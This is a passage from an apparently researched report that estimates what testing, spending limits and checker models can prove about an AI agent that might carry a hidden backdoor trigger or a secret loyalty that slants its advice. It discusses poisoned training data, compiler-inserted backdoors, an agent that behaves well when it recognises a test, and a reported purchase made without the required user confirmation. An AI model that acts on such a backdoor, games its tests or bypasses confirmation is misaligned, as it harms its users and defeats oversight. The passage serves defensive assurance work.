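- *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verified one behavior in a model the size of GPT-2, which was closing a quotation with the right mark. The proof covers a component that the researchers built, not the model's original mechanism, and it holds only for a stated set of prompts. They found a counterexample outside that set.
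- Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on the chance that a model's answer to one prompt has a given property. This deals with random sampling, but for many prompts at once the method gives only statistical assurance.

Even a much faster verifier would need a definition of bad behavior that a program can check. A program could check for "pays an account the owner has not approved" but not for "gives slanted advice." The verifier would also need an exact description of the inputs, and nobody has one for every email a plumber might send. Finally, the model that runs must be the one the verifier checked. According to the survey, a compromised compiler, the software that prepares a model to run, can insert a backdoor after the proof. The proof would also be out of date if a company updated its agent without notice.

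### Limiting harm instead of behavior

The owner can get a worst-case guarantee about her money without one about the model's behavior. Suppose the payment software refuses any payment above $200, any payment that would take the month's total above $600, and any payment to an account she has not approved. These rules depend on only a few facts, so a programmer can check them completely. Whatever the agent reads, she can lose at most $600 a month through that software. Without the monthly limit, the agent could make a hundred payments of $199.

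A spending limit has to be enforced outside the model, because an instruction in the prompt to spend less than $200 is only another input to the model. Rabanser and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user confirmation it was supposed to get. Pan and colleagues recommend sending every proposed action through a separate checkpoint that the agent can't disable or change. The owner also has to close other ways to spend, such as a card saved with an online shop.

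A limit this low would stop the agent from paying a house deposit, so larger payments need her confirmation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed nearly a million actions by agents built on its models and found that 0.8 percent seemed irreversible. If the same share applied to the household's requests, she would confirm about 146 a year. At 30 seconds each, that would take 73 minutes, compared with 152 hours to confirm everything. The household's share may be higher because nearly half the actions in the sample were for software engineering, whereas her agent sends many emails. Anthropic's figure also relies on its own model's judgment of what was irreversible.

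People may stop reading the requests they approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but interrupting an agent can't reverse a completed transfer. If the confirmation message reads only "Pay the plumber $5,000?", the user will probably say yes. The bank's software, not the agent, should write the message, and it should include the account number and a warning that the account is new.

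A second model could check payments before they go through. If it misses a tenth of the wrong payments, and its misses are unrelated to the first model's errors, the expected loss from the expensive agent falls from $10,000 a year to $1,000. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so their error rates can't be multiplied. A copy of a backdoored model that reads the same email might approve the same payment. Even models from two companies could share a backdoor if both trained on the same poisoned web pages. The owner would do better to use a model from another company and show it only the proposed payment and her list of known accounts.

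The checker also raises false alarms. If it wrongly stops 1 percent of all 18,250 requests, she has to review about 180 false alarms to catch two real errors. If it checks only the 20 payments a year that go to new accounts, she sees about one false alarm every five years at the same rate.

None of these measures would catch slanted advice. If the agent recommends the insurer Corvane and the owner agrees, she approves the payment herself, to a genuine account and for the amount she expects. If the policy costs $600 a year more than an equally good one, she would overpay by $9,000 over 15 years without the agent breaking any rule. A second model might notice the bias if she asked it for its own shortlist before showing it the agent's recommendation, though it could have its own biases. Spending limits also wouldn't stop the agent from sending her medical letters to a stranger, so she needs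 separate limits on whom it can write to. Christiano warns that serious harm is possible even when every decision is low-stakes, if it builds up in many small steps that people can't understand.

### What average testing is worth

Testing an agent on ordinary requests can still rule out frequent disloyalty. If the agent gave a recognizably slanted answer to 1 in 100 such requests, 299 tests would very probably expose it. To evade these tests, an attacker must make the behavior rare or hard to recognize, which usually makes it less useful to him.

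A trigger that almost never fires may do little harm. The household would meet the random one-in-a-million trigger described earlier only about once in 55 years. With $5,000 at stake each time, the expected loss is about $90 a year, and a $200 limit on each payment reduces it to about $4. Testing bounds how often the agent errs, and payment limits bound how much each error costs. If the owner would notice any wrong payment and sees none for a year, she can put her expected loss at no more than about $600 a year, or three errors of $200 each.

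That calculation multiplies the error rate by a typical loss, so it fails if the trigger tends to occur when a large sum is at stake. A backdoor that fires once in 55 years could still cost the family its house deposit if that payment is what triggers it. The error rate may also be wrong for her, because a trigger tied to private context can be common in one household and absent from everybody else's tests. An attacker who can send the trigger by email controls how often it occurs and can wait until the testing is over.

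Harm that is tolerable for one household can be very large in total. Suppose a million households use the same agent with the same $600 monthly limit, and its trigger is a date. Their records would be clean until that day, when they could lose $600 million. A hidden preference for Pellworth that costs each of these households $8 a year would bring the company $8 million a year in extra sales. No owner would have much reason to investigate $8, so the developer, a regulator or a group of owners comparing their results would have to find it.

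## How much testing a credible assurance would take

An auditing firm that spent $300,000 on model fees could show that an agent misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 1.7 million requests, provided its test requests resemble real ones. The household's owner, working alone for a month, could only show that the rate is below 1 in 150. Neither result covers a trigger that the tests didn't include. Testers can learn far more for the same money if they know where to look, but they first have to show that they do.

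### What the tester has to state

The claim "this agent is safe" is too vague to test. An assurance about average usage already specifies the behavior, the population of inputs, the tolerated rate and the confidence. A credible assurance also specifies the recognition rate, how the tester measured it, and the exact version tested, including the model, its standing instructions, tools and settings.

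Testers often leave out the recognition rate, which is the share of bad answers their reviewers catch. They can measure it by mixing known bad answers into the ones the reviewers read. If the reviewers catch 50 out of 100, the true rate is probably between 40 and 60 percent. A cautious tester would use 40 percent, which requires a quarter more tests than using 50 percent.

### A budget for four testers

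Companies that rent out models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes than for text it reads. Prices differ between models and change often, so the budget below assumes $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written.

It also makes these assumptions:

- Each test is a request that the agent completes in one step, reading 4,000 tokens and writing 500. This costs about 2 cents.
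- Owners write their own tests and read the answers, which takes two minutes per test.
- The auditing firm and the developer use a second model to judge the answers, at 1 cent each. It wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, and a person spends five minutes on each flag.
- All four testers recognize half of the bad answers they get.
- The tests are independent, come from the population the claim covers, and turn up nothing bad.

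By the rule of three, n clean tests then rule out, with 95 percent confidence, firing rates above 3/(n × 0.5), or 6/n.

| Tester | Tests | Model fees | People's time | Lowest firing rate excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user, an hour a day for 30 days | 900 | $18 | 30 hours | 1 in 150 |
| A community of 10,000, with 100 tests each | 1 million | $20,000 | 33,000 hours | 1 in 170,000 |
| An auditing firm | 10 million | $300,000 | 830 hours | 1 in 1.7 million |
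| A developer | 1 billion | $30 million | 83,000 hours | 1 in 170 million |

At 50 requests a day, the user's result is still consistent with a bad action every three days, the community's with one every nine years, and the firm's with one every 91 years.

Each tester chooses how many tests to run, and the fees rise in proportion. The developer would pay less than $30 million because it runs the model on its own computers, but it would need about 40 people for a year to check the flags. A less accurate judge would add to that work. Lamerton and Roger compared their judge with their own reading of 50 conversations. The judge found every case of the loyalty that they did, but also reported it in five conversations where they found none.

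Real agent tasks also cost more than 2 cents. An agent typically rereads the whole conversation at every step, so a 20-step task that adds 1,000 tokens per step would cost about $1, and the firm's 10 million tests would cost about $10 million. Many companies charge less for text the model has already read, which would lower that total.

### What aviation did

Engineers met this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Regulators wanted the chance of a catastrophic failure to be about one in a billion on a 10-hour flight. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long testers would have to wait to see such a system fail once. At that rate, the average time between failures is 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running ten copies at once would shorten the wait to about 114,000 years, and running 10,000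 would shorten it to 114 years.

They also considered two ways around the problem. One was to fix each fault as it appeared and project how reliability would improve. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which the first six fixes had cut a program's failure rate from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent. On that trend, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the target, and testers would need about 340,000 years just to find the 23rd fault.

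Another approach was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority answer. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Butler and Finelli add that no test of feasible length can establish independence for very reliable programs. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Similarly, if an agent and a second model that checks its payments both pass their tests, that doesn't show that they fail independently.

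Aviation engineers didn't run the tests, and relied mainly on evidence about how developers had specified, reviewed and checked the software, though they still calculated the chance that hardware would break. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, on the grounds that the available methods did not deserve confidence. NASA researchers also argued for simpler designs. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler called for mathematical proofs for life-critical systems and pointed out that such proofs are only possible if engineers design the system with proof in mind. The spending limits described in the previous section follow the same approach.

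Language models can be tested much faster than they are used, which is hard to do with a flight computer that handles about ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli showed that the testing time falls sharply for a system that receives few inputs but can process each one quickly. With a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing instead of 1.14 million. The household's agent receives 50 requests a day. At a thousand requests a second, a developer could run a billion in 12 days, the equivalent of 55,000 years of the household's use. Time is therefore less of an obstacle than in aviation. The harder tasks are judging the answers, which Butler and Finelli also warned about, and finding a billion requests that resemble real ones.

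### What happened with self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

| What the miles would show, with 95 percent confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
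|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| A death rate 20 percent below that of human drivers, with 80 percent power | 11 billion | 500 years |

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level and the outcome measured. Accepting 50 percent confidence, as the car industry sometimes does for components, would cut the distance from 275 million miles to 64 million. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the corresponding claim about injuries.

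Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show safety by test driving alone. They suggested simulations, scenario tests, limited pilot programs, and regulations that change as evidence comes in. The industry has moved partly in this direction. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the table's top row. It decides whether a car is ready using a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, and uses the miles driven to check that decision afterward. Waymo (2026) also describes a formal safety review before deployment, with published acceptance criteria.

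Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to answer the easier questions about their safety. By the company's own figures, they were in 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. But Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. It also describes an independent study of 50 million miles by an insurers' research institute, which found 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile. The overall crash rate was 68 percent lower than for human drivers, but this average for all cities hid a rate in Austin that was 4 percent higher.

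Testing an agent for hidden triggers is harder than testing a self-driving taxi. A crash is obvious, so its recognition rate is close to 1, while a slanted recommendation may look like good advice. Researchers know how often human drivers crash, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often human assistants give disloyal advice. A taxi company also collects its miles on the streets where its passengers travel, whereas testers usually invent the requests they send to an agent.

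### What lowers the cost

A tester can save the most by sending prompts that are more likely to contain the trigger. Suppose her search makes the trigger k times as common in her tests as in real use. The number of clean tests she needs is then

n = 3 / (k × q × r × d)

where q is the trigger rate in real use, and r and d are as before. For the payment backdoor, with two triggering emails a year, r at 0.7 and d at 0.5, random requests would take about 78,000 tests, or $2,300 at 3 cents each. If she writes only about invoices and suppliers and this makes k equal to 100, she needs 780 tests, or $23.

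The tester can run fewer tests only if her prompts really are k times as likely as random ones to contain the trigger. If they were no more likely, 780 tests would have had only a 3 percent chance of exposing the backdoor. She can't measure k on the model she is testing because she doesn't know whether it has a trigger. She has to measure it on models in which other people have planted triggers without telling her what they are. After she writes her prompts, those people count how many contain each trigger. If a trigger occurs in 1 of 100,000 real requests and in 20 of her 10,000 prompts, k is 200 for that trigger.

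An average k can mislead. Suppose k is 200 for five of ten planted triggers and zero for the other five. The average is 100, but a clean result provides no evidence against half the triggers. Reporting how many planted triggers the whole search finds is more useful. If the search finds all of them in 59 models, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that it would find at least 95 percent of triggers of the same kind. If it misses one, she needs 93 models for the same claim.

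The planted triggers also have to resemble the ones the auditor is worried about, and realistic triggers take more data to train. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 1,000 training examples for a fixed phrase but used about 60,000 conversations for a narrow secret loyalty. The value of k can also depend on a hint. Lamerton and Roger's question techniques worked only when the auditor knew which politician was involved, so an auditor who succeeded with that hint couldn't claim the same success rate when she has no hint about the model.

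Other methods reduce the work in a different part of the search. Angell and colleagues can estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and shift their sampling toward partly written answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. Both methods are useful if the payload rarely follows the trigger, but neither they nor forecasts such as those by Jones and colleagues help the tester find a prompt that contains the trigger.

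Putting many candidate triggers in one prompt also saves money. Testing 10,000 names separately, with three prompts each, would cost $900. Listing 100 names per prompt cuts this to 300 prompts, plus a few dozen more to find the trigger in a suspicious list by repeatedly halving it. The saving is even larger for triggers that need two names at once. Testing every pair of about 10,000 names separately, with three prompts each, would take 150 million prompts and cost $4.5 million. With 101 names per prompt, the names can be arranged so that 10,302 prompts cover every pair. Running each of these three times would take about 31,000 prompts and cost roughly $900, plus the cost of processing the longer prompts.

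However, listing many names in one prompt reduces the number of prompts only if the trigger still works often enough among the other names. If a list of 100 names lowers the chance of the payload from 70 percent to 5 percent, the tester needs 59 repeats of each list, or 5,900 prompts, which is still about a fifth as many as testing the names separately. If the chance falls to 0.7 percent, she needs about 43,000 prompts, more than testing the names separately would take. An attacker could cause this by training the model to ignore the trigger when other names appear beside it.

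Evidence about how the model was made can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose the owner will accept a 0.5 percent chance that her agent has a particular backdoor. If she starts out thinking the chance is 10 percent, her tests need to expose the backdoor about 95 percent of the time. If she starts at 1 percent, they only need to expose it half the time, which takes less than a quarter as many tests. Records of who could change the training data, and a search of that data, might justify the lower starting point. But a search can miss poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger had a model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of poisoning. A sample of that size will almost certainly include a poisoned conversation if 3 percent of the data is poisoned, but will include one less than 10 percent of the time if 0.1 percent is.

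### What raises the cost

Each new version of a model needs new tests. Butler and Finelli treat every repaired program as a separate program with its own failure rate. If a company updates its agent monthly and the community of 10,000 owners repeats its tests each time, the tests take $240,000 in fees and 400,000 hours of members' time each year. Saving the prompts reduces the work, because software can resend them and people can read only the answers that changed. But if the prompts become public, a developer might train later models on them, and a clean result would then be weaker evidence.

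Changing the standing instructions or the tools also calls for new tests. A company that offers five sets of instructions and four sets of tools has 20 configurations to test. If users can switch ten tools on or off separately, there are 1,024 combinations of tools alone. A new tool can also expose the model to triggers from a new source. Once the household connects its calendar, an invitation from a stranger can contain a trigger. Testers could try each tool alone and a sample of combinations, but they would miss a trigger that needs an untested combination.

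Triggers that need several conditions are the most expensive to find because the conditions' rates multiply. If a trigger needs three unrelated conditions and each occurs in 1 of 100 requests, all three occur together in 1 of a million. With r at 0.7 and d at 0.5, random testing would take 8.6 million tests, or about $260,000. A tester who correctly guessed two of the conditions and put them in every prompt would need only about 860 tests, or $26. But if she guesses wrong and always includes a condition that rules out the trigger, such as a second adult in the household when the trigger needs someone living alone, k is zero.

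### Two assurances for the household

The owner could realistically get this assurance:

*With 95 percent confidence, this version of the agent, with our instructions and tools, pays a new account without asking on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary supplier emails about changed bank details.*

It requires 2,995 clean tests. She could have a different model write 3,000 varied emails from plumbers, schools and builders, and replace the payment software with a copy that records payments without sending money. If each test takes five steps, it costs about 13 cents, or $380 in total. A simple program can check the record for payments to new accounts, so d is close to 1 and she doesn't need a model to judge the answers. With two such emails a year, the tolerated rate would mean an average of one wrong payment every 500 years. At $5,000 each, that is an expected loss of at most $10 a year.

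She can afford this because she named the trigger and can easily see the payload. The tests still depend on whether the emails are varied enough to count as independent and whether the agent behaves as it would with real ones. If it recognized 90 percent of them as tests and behaved well on those, she would need ten times as many, which would cost $3,800. She also needs to repeat the tests after every update unless she keeps the version fixed, which is easiest with a model on her own computer. "Ordinary" emails don't include those from an attacker who knows a secret phrase, so she still needs the spending limit.

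Nobody could give her this one:

*With 95 percent confidence, the agent will slant its advice toward someone else's interests on fewer than 1 in a million of our requests next year, whatever happens to us.*

The cost alone puts this testing beyond a household. If a judge recognized only 1 in 100 slanted answers, the claim would take 300 million clean tests and $9 million. Repeating the tests for monthly updates would raise that to $108 million a year. A large developer might be able to afford this, but the claim still would not be credible. The testers could not reliably measure the judge's recognition rate, because they could only plant the kinds of slant they had thought of. They also could not sample from the right population, which is the family's requests next year. Those requests will depend on future illnesses, job changes and letters, and any request could contain the trigger.
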